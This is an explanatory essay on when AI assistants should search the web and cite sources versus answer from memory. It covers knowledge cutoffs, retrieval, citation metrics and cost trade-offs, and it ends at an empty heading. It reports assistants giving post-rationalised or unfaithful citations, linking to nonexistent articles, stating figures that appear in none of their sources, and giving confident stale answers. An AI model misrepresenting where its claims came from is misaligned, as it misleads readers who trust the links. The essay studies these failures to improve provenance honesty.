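# When an AI assistant should search and cite, and when it should answer from memory

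## Two ways of answering, and what a citation is for

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. When someone asks a factual question, the assistant can answer from what the network learned in training. It can also search the web or a fixed collection for documents first, then write the answer with their text added to its input. The two methods often produce the same answer, but they go wrong on different questions and leave the reader with different things to check.

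Suppose a user asks, "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" An assistant working from memory replies "Oasis". That is right, but a wrong answer would have looked the same, so a reader who doubts it has to search for themselves. An assistant that searches replies "Oasis" and adds a link to, say, a history of the club. The reader can open the page, find the sentence about the gig and decide whether to trust it. The link is useful, but less than it seems. The page may not mention the gig. Or it may confirm the answer without having influenced it, because the model would have written "Oasis" whatever the search returned.

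### Facts in the weights

A network's weights are numbers, often billions of them, which training adjusts a little at a time to improve the network's predictions. A sentence about the first gig by the band Oasis shifts many weights slightly, and sentences about other bands and unrelated subjects shift the same ones, so no single weight is an entry for Oasis. *Parametric memory* is whatever the model can afterwards state from its weights without looking anything up ("parameter" is another word for a weight).

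Facts that share weights interfere with one another, and a fact that the training text repeats thousands of times stands out better than one it mentions twice. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put this idea into a formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ran the references through an automated checker, and scored them from 0 to 1 for being real and relevant. For the 16 models in their main analysis the scores roughly followed

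quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

Here P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic (a stand-in for how often the topic appears in training text), and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. The fitted values were 1.48 for α and 0.46 for β, which imply that a model needs about twice the parameters to do equally well on a topic ten times rarer. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best of the 38 models, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32.

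The formula accounts for only about 60% of the variation, and references are an unusually tidy kind of fact, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other questions. The direction agrees with older work. For *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Asai and colleagues wrote 14,000 questions about subjects of varying popularity. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a version of GPT-3 got 19% right and a far smaller model got 16%, which suggested at the time that size did little for rare facts. Size does seem to help, but slowly. In Smith and colleagues' tests, the papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B version.

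This is awkward for a reader because a gap in memory seldom shows up as a blank. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, produced nine references on political science for Smith and colleagues, and eight of them were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years.

The rare facts may not be missing from the model. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about it. To test recall, they asked four plain questions, two in each direction, such as "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and "Who played their first gig at the Boardwalk?" GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and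 a third when they answered without reasoning first.

Popularity mattered mostly for recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed, but it could recall only 84.6% and 63.3% of those stored facts. In models built to reason before answering, doing so recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly. So an assistant that can't recall an obscure fact can try thinking for longer instead of searching. It is uncertain how well this works outside Wikipedia, since even its little-read pages cover fairly prominent things, and 32 papers on rural school dropout are much more obscure.

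### The knowledge cutoff

Recent facts pose a different problem. A model's training text contains little or nothing from after a certain date, called the *knowledge cutoff*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a documentation page, gives a cutoff of June 2026 for a model released on 1 September, and Anthropic lists the same month for the newer Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 30 April 2026. A model is therefore some months out of date when it is released, and it becomes more so while in use.

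A single cutoff date only approximates where a model's knowledge ends. Anthropic defines its "reliable knowledge cutoff" as the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", which allows for patchier knowledge on either side. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, that model's cutoff is March 2026, but its knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains.

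Old copies of web pages can make a model's knowledge older than its newest training data. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and measured which month's text each model predicted best. The paper calls that month the model's effective cutoff. For the RedPajama models it fell in 2019, although the training data included a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Web crawls carry a lot of old text, including outdated copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites, and developers' duplicate filters miss copies that differ slightly, so the old versions outnumbered the new one.

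Asking a model for its cutoff date doesn't settle the question either. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for the points where their scores dropped. The score for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b dropped in September 2023, although OpenAI had declared a cutoff of July 2024 and the model, when asked, gave September 2021. It still attempted about two-thirds of the questions on events after the drop. Claude Sonnet 4, which has a declared cutoff of January 2025, averaged 1.25 out of 2 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. It declined nearly half of the questions from the middle period, so part of that dip may be caution, and the test perhaps understates what the model had stored.

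When asked about events after its training cutoff, a model can invent an answer or give one that used to be right. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) counts these separately as confabulation and stale recall. Of the six small models it compares, the one with the earliest cutoff had the most of both. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for 18 recurring facts, for which a model may give a real answer from an earlier year. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o's fact-checking accuracy fell from 70% on claims from before 2024 to 49% on later ones.

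Stale recall is probably the harder of the two to catch, because the question may not sound like one about recent events. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action. The model relied on older, laxer American standards and didn't mention that standards might have changed. A European rule from February 2024, after the model's likely cutoff, had made that level the legal limit.

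### What happens when an assistant searches

*Retrieval* means fetching documents and giving them to the model before or while it answers. It begins with a query, which may be the user's own question or a rewording of it. A search system compares the query with an index of pages and ranks the pages by how well they match. Software then copies passages from the top-ranked pages into the model's context, the text it takes as input, alongside the question. The model writes its answer by the same kind of prediction as before, with the same weights, but the prediction now also depends on the passages. Some systems have the model write citations as it answers, and others attach sources afterward.

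Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words. One network turned each passage z into a list of numbers d(z), another turned the question x into a list q(x), and the closer the match between the lists, the more weight the passage got:

p(z|x) ∝ exp(d(z)·q(x))

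The system kept the best five or ten passages in training, worked out how probable each possible answer y was given each passage, and added up the results:

p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) p(y|x,z)

An answer came out on top if it was likely given the passages that matched the question best.

A model still uses its parametric memory when it retrieves passages. On one standard set of questions, Lewis and colleagues found that their system was right 11.8% of the time even when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. When the system wrote about Hemingway, a particular passage influenced the first word of *The Sun Also Rises*, but the model could then finish the title without help from the passages.

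That system retrieved for every question. In a current assistant, search is more often a *tool*, a function that the model can call. In its report on Gemini 2.5, Google describes tool use as the ability to "recognize and execute function calls", and gives web search as an example. The model writes either an answer or a request to search. The surrounding software runs any search requested and returns the results, and the model can then answer or search again. The choice between answering from memory and retrieving is the *search decision*. The model can err by *over-search*, searching when that cannot improve the answer, or by *under-search*, failing to search when it would. Over-search wastes time and money (OpenAI charges a fee for each call to a search tool). Under-search is a risk with questions like the one about lead in the blood.

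Getting from one design to the other took only a few years. Lewis and colleagues published a research prototype in 2020. By early 2023 several companies were offering *answer engines*, products that reply to a query with written text and links to sources. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) audited four of them: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. ChatGPT and Google's Bard still gave no citations in the text of their answers. Around the same time, Mallen and colleagues made what they describe as the first study of deciding question by question whether to retrieve, using a rule that retrieved only when the subject's popularity fell below a threshold. *When to Retrieve* (2024) instead trained a model to make that decision, by producing a special marker when it could not answer from memory. Assistants that call search for themselves have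 since become common.

### Support, recall and precision

A cited page *supports* a claim if a careful reader would find the claim there. Liu and colleagues asked human judges whether an ordinary listener would accept the sentence "According to the cited pages, …" with the claim filled in. They used these judgements to compute two scores. *Citation recall* is the share of claims needing a source that are fully supported by their citations. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to.

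Suppose an assistant answers the question about the Boardwalk with four claims and five citations.

| Claim | Citations attached | Citations that support it | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The band was Oasis | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| The club was in Manchester | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| The gig took place in 1991 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| The club has since closed | 1 | 0 | No |

Three of the four claims have full support, so recall is 3/4, or 75%. Four of the five citations support their claim, so precision is 4/5, or 80%. The last claim is true but still counts against the answer, because the scores measure only whether the cited pages support the claims. A false claim therefore gets a perfect score if it cites a page with the same mistake.

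Either score is easy to raise if the other is allowed to fall. Liu and colleagues point out that citing every page on the internet after each sentence would give high recall and very low precision. In one of their small examples, all three statements are supported but only three of the eight citations count, so recall is 100% and precision is 37.5%. They also count citations that fully support a sentence only when taken together. For example, if a sentence says that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, one page may support the first claim and another the second.

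Which statements need a source is a policy choice. Liu and colleagues require one for every statement about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because, they argue, what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. Under that rule, an answer from memory has a citation recall of zero, however accurate it is. The products they audited did cite sources, but still fell well short on both citation recall and precision.

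### Correct but unfaithful

Even when a cited document supports a statement, the citation may misrepresent how the model produced it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) set three conditions for a *faithful citation*: the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. The usual measures of citation quality check only whether the document supports the statement.

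In their example, an assistant asked for the capital of Germany replies "Berlin" and cites a page containing the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin". If the model took the answer from the page, the citation is faithful. But any large model can produce "Berlin" from its weights, and it may have done so and then picked out a page that agreed. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. The reply and the link are identical in both cases, so a reader can't tell from them which one happened. An experimenter might be able to tell by changing the relevant sentence on the page and seeing whether the answer or the citation changes too. Cruder matching is easier to spot, as when the model cites a page about Berlin's nightlife merely because it contains the word "Berlin".

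Whether a model took a claim from the page it cites or from memory seems to matter little when the claim is easy to check. A reader who wants to know whether Berlin is Germany's capital can open the page and find out. It matters more with a long legal or medical document, where the reader cannot readily tell whether the page supports the claim and takes the link as a sign that the model worked from it. If the claim came from memory, it may be as out of date as the advice about lead, even if the link beside it looks current. The Hemingway example also suggests that the two sources cannot always be cleanly separated, since a model can take the start of a phrase from a page and the rest from its weights.

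Wallat and colleagues think a model answering from memory should cite itself or omit the citation. They are asking for *provenance honesty*, which means reporting truthfully whether a claim came from memory, from a page the model read, or from inference. An assistant can meet or violate this standard whether or not it searched, so two questions remain. When should an assistant search, given that it must decide before seeing what a search would find and knows only imperfectly what it can recall? And after answering, how should it tell the reader what it did?

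## The case for searching and citing by default

One view is that an assistant should back each factual claim with a source the reader can open, so it should search before answering unless it has a reason to answer from memory. News organisations hold a version of this view, and Wikipedia's editors have long worked under a similar rule.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, states the case briefly in *Media outlets worldwide join call for AI companies to help protect news* (2025), which sets out five principles written with the World Association of News Publishers. Under the third, the original news source behind AI-generated material "must be apparent and accessible to citizens". The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), produced with the BBC, applies this to individual answers, saying that an assistant "should always provide sources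 to support key claims in its response".

Some products promise something similar. NewsGuard, which rates news sites for reliability, runs a chatbot that answers only from about 12,000 sources its journalists have vetted. It cites the publishers it uses in every response, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *NewsGuard brings fact-checking chatbot to five European countries*. An OpenAI spokesperson said in February 2025 that ChatGPT helps people find good content through "summaries, quotes, clear links, and attribution", the German broadcaster DW reported, which is looser than a promise to cite every claim.

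There are four arguments for searching and citing by default. First, facts change, and a model can't always tell which ones have. Second, without sources, a reader can only trust or distrust an answer as a whole. Third, citations let the reader see who made a claim. Fourth, the people who did the reporting or research deserve credit. The first argument is a reason to search before answering. The other three are reasons to cite sources, which an assistant could also find after answering from memory.

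### Facts change

As the question about lead in factory workers' blood showed, a model can't always identify which of its facts are out of date, so searching only when unsure will miss some of the worst cases. Searching every time might catch them. The answer to "Who is the Pope?" seems settled but can change. In May 2025, ChatGPT told a tester from the Finnish broadcaster Yle that Pope Francis was the current leader of the Catholic Church, although Francis had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him.

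But ChatGPT got that answer wrong even though the source it cited named the right Pope. The EBU gives other examples in which the page itself was out of date. Microsoft's Copilot told a tester from the Canadian broadcaster CBC that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had yet to join. It was accurately reporting a CBC story from 2023, but Sweden joined in 2024 and brought the total to 32. Copilot also told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, and cited a BBC page from 2006.

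So when facts change, searching helps only if it finds a current page and the model follows it. In the NATO case, a model with recent training data might have done better from memory. These tests date from 2025 and assistants have changed since, but both conditions still apply. The links still gave readers a chance to notice the problem, since anyone who opened the bird flu page could have seen its date.

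The argument also covers fewer questions than it first seems to. A question about NATO's membership calls for a search because the alliance could have admitted a new member, whether or not it has. A model can search for officeholders, prices and laws, and give the dates of old battles from memory. A narrow version of this policy could miss the lead question, which is a reason to take a broad view of what might have changed, but not to search for fixed facts such as where Oasis played their first gig.

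### Checking part of an answer

Suppose an assistant makes eight statements about bird flu and one is wrong. The wrong one reads just like the others, so without sources the reader has no good way to identify it. If each statement has a source, the reader can check just the one that matters to them.

Wikipedia's verifiability policy is an older rule built on this idea. Readers must be able to check that editors haven't made things up. Even when an editor is certain of something, a reliable source must already have published it. The burden of proof falls on whoever adds the material, and any other editor may remove a statement that needs a citation and lacks one. An earlier version of the policy used the phrase "verifiability, not truth". The rule suits a site where readers seldom know who wrote a sentence or what that person knew. The EBU makes a similar case for assistants, arguing that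 no human editor oversees their answers.

The comparison is limited because Wikipedia and assistants differ in who checks the citations. A Wikipedia article has many readers, and one who finds a bad citation can flag or remove it for everyone else. An assistant's answer usually has one reader. If that person doesn't open the link, probably nobody will, and few readers open links. This may explain why Wikipedia lets editors cite a source that is expensive or hard to reach, since someone else may be able to consult it, while the EBU counts a paywalled source as a failure. The EBU also counts as a failure a German-language documentary that Copilot cited in an answer written in English.

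Links can also make an answer look easier to check than it is. ChatGPT gave the Swiss broadcaster SRF precise figures on Chinese exports that appeared in neither of the pages it cited, and SRF's journalist found it nearly impossible to work out whether they were true. Sometimes there are too many links. When the BBC asked Gemini about bird flu, the answer had 20 sources and listed 11 symptoms with a separate citation for each. A single page from the US Centers for Disease Control would have covered the list. Perplexity attached 19 links to an answer about deaths in an earthquake in Myanmar and referred to only three of them.

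Even if most readers never check sources, a source is valuable to someone about to act on the answer. In *Situating Search*, Shah and Bender (2022) borrow an example from earlier work on chatbot safety in which a person taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, asks how many drinks they can have that evening. A confident wrong answer with no accessible source puts them in immediate danger. This person has much more reason to open a link than someone settling a pub argument. The case for citing sources so that readers can check them is therefore strongest where mistakes do the most harm.

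### Who is speaking

Chirag Shah, an information scientist, and Emily Bender, a linguist, objected to Google's proposals to have language models answer search queries directly. They argued partly on technical grounds, saying that language models do no reasoning and get sums right only when they happen to assemble the right text from their training data. Later models have made that claim outdated. Their main objection was about what people are doing when they search, and it doesn't depend on how capable the models are.

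Shah and Bender's best example is a tenant who types "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" The relevant pages come from government offices, religious and secular charities, and predatory organisations. A list of search results shows the tenant this range, with a name next to each entry, but an answer that blends several pages hides it, even with a link or two. Shah and Bender ask where a reader would find the "toe-holds" to work out where the information came from and how it might be biased. They want search systems to "foreground sources".

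In an interview for the University of Washington's *Preserving context and user intent in the future of web search* (2022), Bender described a friend who wanted to speak to an advice nurse. The friend waited on hold for a long time, then reached a nurse who couldn't help because the friend was on the wrong medical plan. Bender said a page of links would have made the different plans easy to see, but she also said a person might have asked for more details before answering. An assistant could do that too, without citing anything, so showing sources isn't the only way to fix this kind of mistake.

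Knowing the source matters most when the source has an interest in the answer. When asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini cited two Kremlin pages and one from the Russian embassy in Ireland. According to the EBU, the answer left out that changes to the Russian constitution had helped keep him in office. A reader who sees the Kremlin's name can suspect that something is missing. But a source's name helps only readers who recognise it. When Perplexity cited *De Speld* on whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, it didn't mention that *De Speld* is a Dutch satirical site. NewsGuard vets publishers beforehand for its chatbot, so readers don't have to assess them, but they do have to trust NewsGuard's judgement.

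Shah and Bender only partly support answer engines. They accept that a conversational system can be useful for finding a known item, but three links under an answer show only the pages the software picked, and the tenant facing eviction still can't see what it left out. For a simple lookup, such as the height of Mount Fuji, it rarely matters which source the answer comes from. The case for showing sources is much stronger for the tenant's question, because the sources have different motives and the tenant's main problem is choosing between them.

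### Credit for the work

The argument from credit is that assistants owe recognition to the people whose work they use, and it could hold even if no reader benefited from a citation. News organisations press it hardest. The EBU principles require permission to use news content, "fair" recognition of its value, and a visible source. *Join the call for truth in AI with FACTS IN : FACTS OUT*, from the media companies' association FIPP, sums up the permission requirement as "No consent – no content". In July 2026 the EBU's Luis Jiménez complained that AI companies were placing themselves between newsrooms and audiences and making bylines invisible, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

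Part of the case for citing is financial. Shah, writing in Route Fifty (2023), expected websites to lose revenue when models answered from their content without naming them. DW's director general, Barbara Massing, warned in DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* that without proper attribution, publishers lose the ability to produce fact-checked journalism.

A link gives a newsroom credit, but it brings in money only if readers follow it or the AI company pays. The EBU and BBC point out that answer-first products reduce traffic to publishers. Searching by default could make matters worse for a publisher that has not given permission, because the assistant would use its pages more often. The publishers are asking for something closer to a licence with a citation attached. NewsGuard's chatbot comes closest to this, since it shares revenue with the publishers it cites.

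Citations also have to credit the right people. Perplexity wrote "According to RTBF" about articles that the Belgian broadcaster had taken almost entirely from news agencies. Gemini linked to nonexistent articles that it attributed to the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, which worried that readers would think it had quietly deleted them. Post-rationalised citations, which are added to claims the model already knew, can also misplace credit. The reader can still use the cited page to check the claim and see who stands behind it, but the credit goes to whichever page the search turned up, and the people whose work taught the model the fact may get none.

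### What needs no source

People who favour citing by default still exempt many statements. Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires citations for quotations, for contentious material about people who are living or recently died, and for anything that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge. For other statements, a reliable source must exist, but editors don't have to cite it. In 2007, Wikipedia editors began an essay called "You don't need to cite that the sky is blue", which their newspaper, The Signpost, reprinted as *Yes, the sky is blue* (2022). Another Wikipedia essay, *Must I add a citation?*, warns that citing sources for such obvious statements can be over-citation.

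Harvard University's *The Exception*, a guide for students, exempts widely known facts from citation, such as the molecular structure of water or that Andrew Jackson was the seventh American president. Under the guide, students who are unsure should cite, because an unnecessary citation does little harm. The EBU asks for sources only for "key claims". Both are less strict than the rule of Liu and colleagues, which has no exception for obvious facts.

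Wikipedia requires a source for a statement that other people are likely to doubt, however sure the writer is. An assistant that followed this rule would cite a claim that a reasonable reader might question, even if it could safely make the claim from memory. It would also find a source whenever the user asked for one, since asking is a kind of challenge. By contrast, Gemini told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that Türkiye's status with the EU was too widely known to need a link to NOS's reporting, and the EBU listed the reply as an example of inappropriate tone.

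The EBU's rules are for news, Wikipedia's are for encyclopedia articles, and Shah and Bender write about searching. None of them had sums, poems or comments on a user's cover letter in mind, but the argument from checking suggests how to treat these. A reader can check a sum by redoing it and check comments on a cover letter against the letter. A poem usually makes no factual claim. If an assistant states that NATO grew from 30 members to 32, an increase of two, the reader needs a source for the membership figures but not for the subtraction.

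Citation rules are harder to apply to longer reasoning. Wikipedia forbids editors from combining sources to support a conclusion that none of them states. An assistant can't sensibly adopt that ban, because people often want it to draw such conclusions. It can cite the facts it starts from and say that the conclusion is its own inference.

Any rule based on what readers are likely to doubt will sometimes be wrong. On Wikipedia, a reader who wants a source can easily add a "citation needed" tag. An assistant's user can similarly ask for a source, which makes it less risky to leave one out at first. But a user who doesn't know that an answer is out of date has no reason to ask for one.

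## The case for answering from memory unless a search is likely to help

A second view treats searching as one means to a better answer. On this view, because every search uses resources, an assistant should answer from memory unless it expects a search to improve the answer enough to justify using them. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) breaks the decision into three questions: whether the model can answer well enough without help, whether the tool would improve the answer if it can't, and whether the improvement is worth the resources. The paper also points out that if a model can answer perfectly on its own, a tool can only leave the answer unchanged or make it worse. For example, if an assistant is asked for the capital of France, a search would add only a link.

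People who hold this view can still value sources. They disagree with those who would search by default about how valuable a source is when the answer is already very likely to be right.

### What a search costs

The most obvious drawback of searching is delay. In one test reported in *Decoupling Search from Reasoning* (2026), a response took about 4.6 seconds with a fresh search and 1.5 seconds when the system reused stored results from the same query. Hard research questions take much longer. In *Question's Gambit* (2026), GPT-5.5 typically searched many times before answering, and each question took a median of 98 seconds and cost about $0.55.

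A single search is cheap by comparison. *Decoupling Search from Reasoning* tested five models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are hard to answer from memory. The models averaged 30.8% without searching and 87.7% with their developers' own search tools, which cost 2 cents a question. They averaged 83.3% with an outside service that cost less than a tenth of a cent a question. Each extra right answer cost about 3.5 cents in search fees with the developers' tools and about a tenth of a cent with the outside service, so money is a weak reason not to search on questions like these.

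The price of searching matters more when the model already knows most of the answers. In *SearchHorizonBench*, Ning, Li and Kong (2026) gave a DeepSeek model 400 questions that required it to combine facts from several Wikipedia pages. Allowing it to search raised its score from 69.4% to 73.6%, but also raised the average amount of text it processed per question from 1,069 to 6,829 tokens, the word fragments by which developers charge. At the paper's example price of $1 per million tokens, each extra right answer cost about 14 cents, which is a lot for a trivia question but very little for a question about a drug dose. The price of a search also differs between systems. *DeepStress* (2026) counts each search as equal to 500 generated tokens, but notes that a system searching its own document collection would need a different figure.

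Searching can also leak private information, because the assistant has to send a query to a search system. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied 171,264 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek that 613 people donated. They traced about 80% of the terms in the assistants' first queries to the conversation history and 30% to the latest message, with some terms in both. So a diagnosis that a user mentioned ten messages ago could end up in a query about something else. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, list queries among the ways assistants can leak sensitive data.

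Removing names from search queries may not be enough to protect private information. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) considers assistants that work with a company's private documents and also search the web. Each query may look harmless, but someone who sees many of them can piece together what the documents say. For example, a query about a drug's patents and another about a rival's clinical trial might together reveal a planned product. Answering from memory doesn't send anything to another company, though the assistant's developer still receives the conversation.

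A search also brings text written by strangers into the model's context. Some of it is false, and some may have been published to influence the model's answer. For example, a company that wants assistants to recommend its product can publish pages written to match their likely queries. Training text contains falsehoods and advertising too, but a new page can affect an answer through search within hours of being published. It would also be one of only a handful of search results, whereas in training it would be one page among billions.

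Finally, an assistant that searches may do little more than summarise whatever ranked first. Amani and colleagues found that the search engines returned between 5 and 14 results per query on average. Ten websites supplied 21% of ChatGPT's results and 32% of Grok's. Reddit and YouTube were prominent in both, but absent from Claude's results. Someone asking which laptop to buy could therefore get different advice depending on which search engine the assistant uses, and probably wouldn't know why. A model learns from far more text, so its answer from memory might be more balanced. But that answer shows none of its sources, so it wouldn't help Shah and Bender's tenant facing eviction.

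### The PopQA experiment

In 2022, Mallen and colleagues ran the experiment that did most to establish this view. The best model available to them was a version of GPT-3. They wanted to know when retrieval works better than memory, so they took facts from Wikidata, a public database in which each fact links a subject to an object through a relationship, such as a film to its director. They wrote a question template for each of 16 relationships, such as "In what city was [subject] born?", and filled in the subjects to create PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions. They measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page.

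Ten models answered questions first from memory and then with one paragraph retrieved from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. From memory, GPT-3 got 35% right, and did better the more popular the subject was. But when asked which country something is in, models did well even on obscure subjects, seemingly because they could guess from the name.

Retrieval raised GPT-3's score by about 7 points and helped most with rare subjects. On the 4,000 least popular, GPT-Neo 2.7B, a far smaller model, did better with retrieval than GPT-3 did without it. On popular subjects, GPT-3 did at least as well from memory as with retrieval.

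| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong from memory | 17% | 49% |

Retrieval corrected 17% of GPT-3's answers and turned another 10% from right to wrong. The retrieved paragraph contained the right answer in 88% of the cases where retrieval helped but only 14% of the cases where it hurt, so most of the damage came from fetching the wrong paragraph. GPT-3 would have scored 51% if it had always used whichever of memory or retrieval worked, compared with 41% for always retrieving.

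Mallen and colleagues tried to capture some of that gain by retrieving only when a subject's popularity was below a threshold, which they set separately for each relationship. They used three-quarters of the questions to find the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy, tested them on the remaining quarter, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. The best version scored 46.5%, 5.3 points more than any method that treated all questions alike. In that version, when a subject was above the threshold, GPT-3 wrote a short background passage from memory before answering.

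The rule also saved money. Answering a thousand questions cost $0.46 from memory and $3.08 with retrieval, mainly because the retrieved paragraphs made the input longer. The rule cut GPT-3's costs by up to half. With a keyword search engine, GPT-3 needed retrieval for only 40% of questions. The rule saved little with small models, which answered so poorly from memory that they needed retrieval for nearly every question.

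Popularity still affects how much models recall, although GPT-3 is long obsolete and current assistants can read several pages where Mallen and colleagues supplied one paragraph. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 produced 24% of the reference facts about the least popular subjects and 39% of those about the most popular. Its accuracy barely changed, with 76% and 79% of its statements correct. GPT-5.4 therefore seems to omit more about obscure subjects without being wrong much more often, which makes answering from memory safer for it than it was for GPT-3.

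### Why popularity was not enough

The main problem with the threshold, which *When to Retrieve* pointed out, is that most questions have no popularity score. PopQA's questions have scores because Mallen and colleagues built each one around a Wikidata entry. Someone who asks why their boiler keeps losing pressure hasn't named anything with its own page views.

A popularity threshold can also mislead an assistant, because it estimates whether a model learned a fact but not whether the fact has changed since. The Pope is an extremely popular subject, so an assistant using the threshold would answer questions about him from memory, even in the weeks after a new Pope takes office.

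In *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to decide when Llama 3.1 8B should retrieve, based on the popularity of whatever the question mentioned, as measured by page views. They tested it on six standard question sets. On five of them it retrieved for 84–100% of questions, so it rarely left the model to answer from memory. On one of these five, which consists of real Google queries, it scored 49.8%, compared with 49.6% for always retrieving and 60.8% for choosing perfectly each time, so it captured almost none of the possible gain. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model that often needs help, and popularity may be more useful with a larger one.

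Other researchers have looked for better ways to tell when a search is likely to help. Many methods need either the model's training text, which developers seldom release, or extra calls to the model, which offset some of the savings from skipping a search. *Embedding-Informed Adaptive Retrieval-Augmented Generation of Large Language Models* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs neither, because it examines how the model internally represents the words of the question.

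### The decision as a formula

Popularity was a proxy for a more general comparison between the expected benefit of a search and its drawbacks. Decision theorists have studied this kind of problem since at least 1961, when Raiffa and Schlaifer wrote about the value of information. *Value of Information* (2026) applies their idea to an assistant that could ask its user a clarifying question. The assistant estimates how well it would do if it acted now and how well it would do if it heard the answer first, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

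None of these papers gives the formula below, which is a simplified version of the same idea for a single question and a single search. The assistant should search if

(p_search − p_memory) × L + v > c

Here p_search and p_memory are the chances of answering correctly after a search and from memory. L is the loss from a wrong answer, v is the value to the reader of a source they can check, and c is the downside of searching, including delay, money spent and lost privacy. L, v and c must be in the same units.

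Suppose L = 10, c = 1 and v = 0, so a wrong answer is ten times as bad as having to search, and the reader has no use for a source. The probabilities in these examples are invented. For a country's capital, the assistant has a 0.999 chance of being right from memory and a 0.99 chance after a search, which might turn up a bad page. The left side is (0.99 − 0.999) × 10 = −0.09, which is less than 1, so the assistant should answer from memory. For a country's current population, the chances are 0.4 from memory and 0.9 after a search. The left side is (0.9 − 0.4) × 10 = 5, so the assistant should search.

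Rearranging the formula gives the improvement in accuracy that a search has to offer:

p_search − p_memory > (c − v) / L

With the values above, searching has to raise the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points. If L rises to 100, that threshold falls to one point. For the person on OxyContin who asks how many drinks they can have, suppose the model has a 0.97 chance of being right from memory and 0.98 after a search. With L = 10, the left side of the original formula is 0.1, so the assistant would answer from memory. With L = 1,000, which seems more reasonable when a mistake could kill someone, the left side is 10, so the assistant should search.

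If v = 1, the source alone offsets the drawbacks of searching, so any improvement in accuracy justifies a search. If v = 2, the assistant should look up even the capital, since −0.09 + 2 = 1.91, which is more than 1. Raising L could never justify that search, because in this example searching makes the answer slightly less likely to be right.

So those who favour searching by default can accept the formula and argue that v is at least as large as c for most factual claims. Whether they are right is hard to settle, because few readers open links but those who do may need them most. Some of the value also goes to the credited publisher, and an assistant concerned only with its user would not count it.

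The formula also leaves out the option of saying "I don't know", which may be better than either a guess or an expensive search. It also doesn't account for the extra harm a wrong answer may do if a link beside it makes people believe it.

An assistant could be more accurate if it chose well when to search. Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 describe 500 people, places and other things that had come up in real conversations. It scored 0.85 for factual accuracy when it never searched, 0.86 when it always searched, and 0.85 when it chose whether to search. Using the more accurate of the answers with and without search for each item would have scored 0.94, with searches for only 39% of the items. But that choice relies on knowing how accurate both answers turned out to be. GPT-5.5's answers also vary from one run to the next, so some of the gain is probably luck.

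Ning and colleagues reduced the role of luck by running each method several times on every question. They used two trial runs of each method to choose between searching and not searching, then scored the choice on separate runs. This was no more accurate than always searching, but it cost less. At the paper's example prices, and ignoring the cost of the trial runs, the overall benefit over the best fixed policy was equivalent to getting 2.5% more questions right. On these questions, then, the reason to answer from memory is almost entirely to avoid wasted searches, rather than searches that do harm.

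### Estimating the chance of being right

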